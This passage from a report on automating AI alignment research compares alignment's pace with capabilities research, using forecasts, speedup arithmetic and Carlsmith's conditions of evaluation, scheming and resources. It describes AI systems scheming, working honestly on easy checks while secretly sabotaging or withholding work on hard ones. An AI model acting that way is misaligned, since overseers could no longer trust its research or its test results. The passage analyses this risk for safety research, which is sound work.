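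The paper also combines its trend with an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could sustain algorithmic progress by itself. If AI does all the research, it can sustain progress across most of the range of assumptions the economists consider plausible. If people still account for a third of research spending, AI can do so only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Agent-run alignment research currently looks more like the second case, since human work took 63% of the budget in the earlier example covering 70 alignment failures.

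These forecasts indicate how much time alignment research has, not how fast it will progress. As of early December 2026, a median of 2030.5 leaves about 3.6 years, and a median of 2028.9 leaves about two. Alignment researchers would have to work 1.8 times as fast to get the same amount done before the earlier date, which would use up most of the 2.4-fold speedup from the first example.

### Whether alignment gains on capabilities

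The amount of alignment research done before models reach a dangerous level of capability depends on how fast alignment research goes relative to capabilities research. Suppose agents can take over 80% of capabilities research but only 60% of alignment research, and do their share of each 30 times as fast. Capabilities research then goes 4.4 times as fast and alignment research 2.4 times as fast, so 46% less alignment research gets done before any given capability level than would have been done without agents.

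Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes this as a race between two feedback loops. More capable AI speeds up work on capabilities in one loop and work on making such AI safe in the other. In the worst case, the capabilities loop takes off while the safety loop still depends on slow and scarce human researchers.

For the second loop to keep up, Carlsmith thinks developers have to meet three conditions:

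- **Evaluation.** People need to be able to judge automated alignment research, including the parts that they can't test by experiment or check by formal proof.
- **Scheming.** Developers must either prevent AI systems from secretly working against their research or find a way to get good research from systems that would do so.
- **Resources.** The work needs enough time, data, compute and staff, and companies have to choose to provide them.

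Poor evaluation raises the cost of checks and hides false findings. Scheming could also make success on small tests useless for predicting success on important ones, because a system might work honestly on easy questions and sabotage or withhold its work on the rest. A team would then need stricter checks on everything. The third condition limits the total number of findings, even if each one is cheap.

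Carlsmith compares how people evaluate different kinds of research. On some tasks, they only have to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether the data support the hypothesis. In conceptual work, such as philosophy, they can do little but think about it, and experts often disagree. Capabilities research has many tasks of the first kind, while alignment research has some of all three. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about errors that reviewers miss applies mainly to conceptual work.

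Slower feedback could hold alignment research back even when a failure is measurable. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may take days to appear. If a capabilities team can test an idea in one day and an alignment team needs three, the capabilities team can learn from 365 successive tests a year and the alignment team from only about 120, a gap that more agents can't close.

The more hopeful argument is that capabilities researchers also need good judgment. Carlsmith notes that difficulties with evaluation can slow the automation of their work too. These difficulties also hold back much commercially valuable automation, so companies have reasons unrelated to safety to solve them. Models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks support the first point, since METR chose those tasks for their relevance to AI research. But models had these weaknesses throughout the year in which Anthropic's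 progress roughly doubled in speed, so any delay the weaknesses cause was not enough to prevent that.

Carlsmith doubts that the comparison with other fields is very reassuring, because mistakes in those fields may matter less and solutions developed for science in general could arrive after capabilities research has taken off. Using automated empirical researchers to run tests that help the rest of the field is more promising. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on methods for detecting scheming, or on whether a model that behaves well on easily checked tasks also behaves well on tasks that are harder to check.

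A developer can also change the ratio by dividing its resources differently. Suppose it assigns 5% of its agents and processors to alignment and 95% to capabilities, and that quadrupling a field's resources doubles its pace, as the duplication exponent of 0.5 mentioned earlier implies. Raising alignment's share to 20% would double the pace of alignment research and slow capabilities research by about 8%. The developer would then do about 2.2 times as much alignment research before reaching each new level of capability. Cheaper agents leave the ratio unchanged if they help both kinds of research equally.
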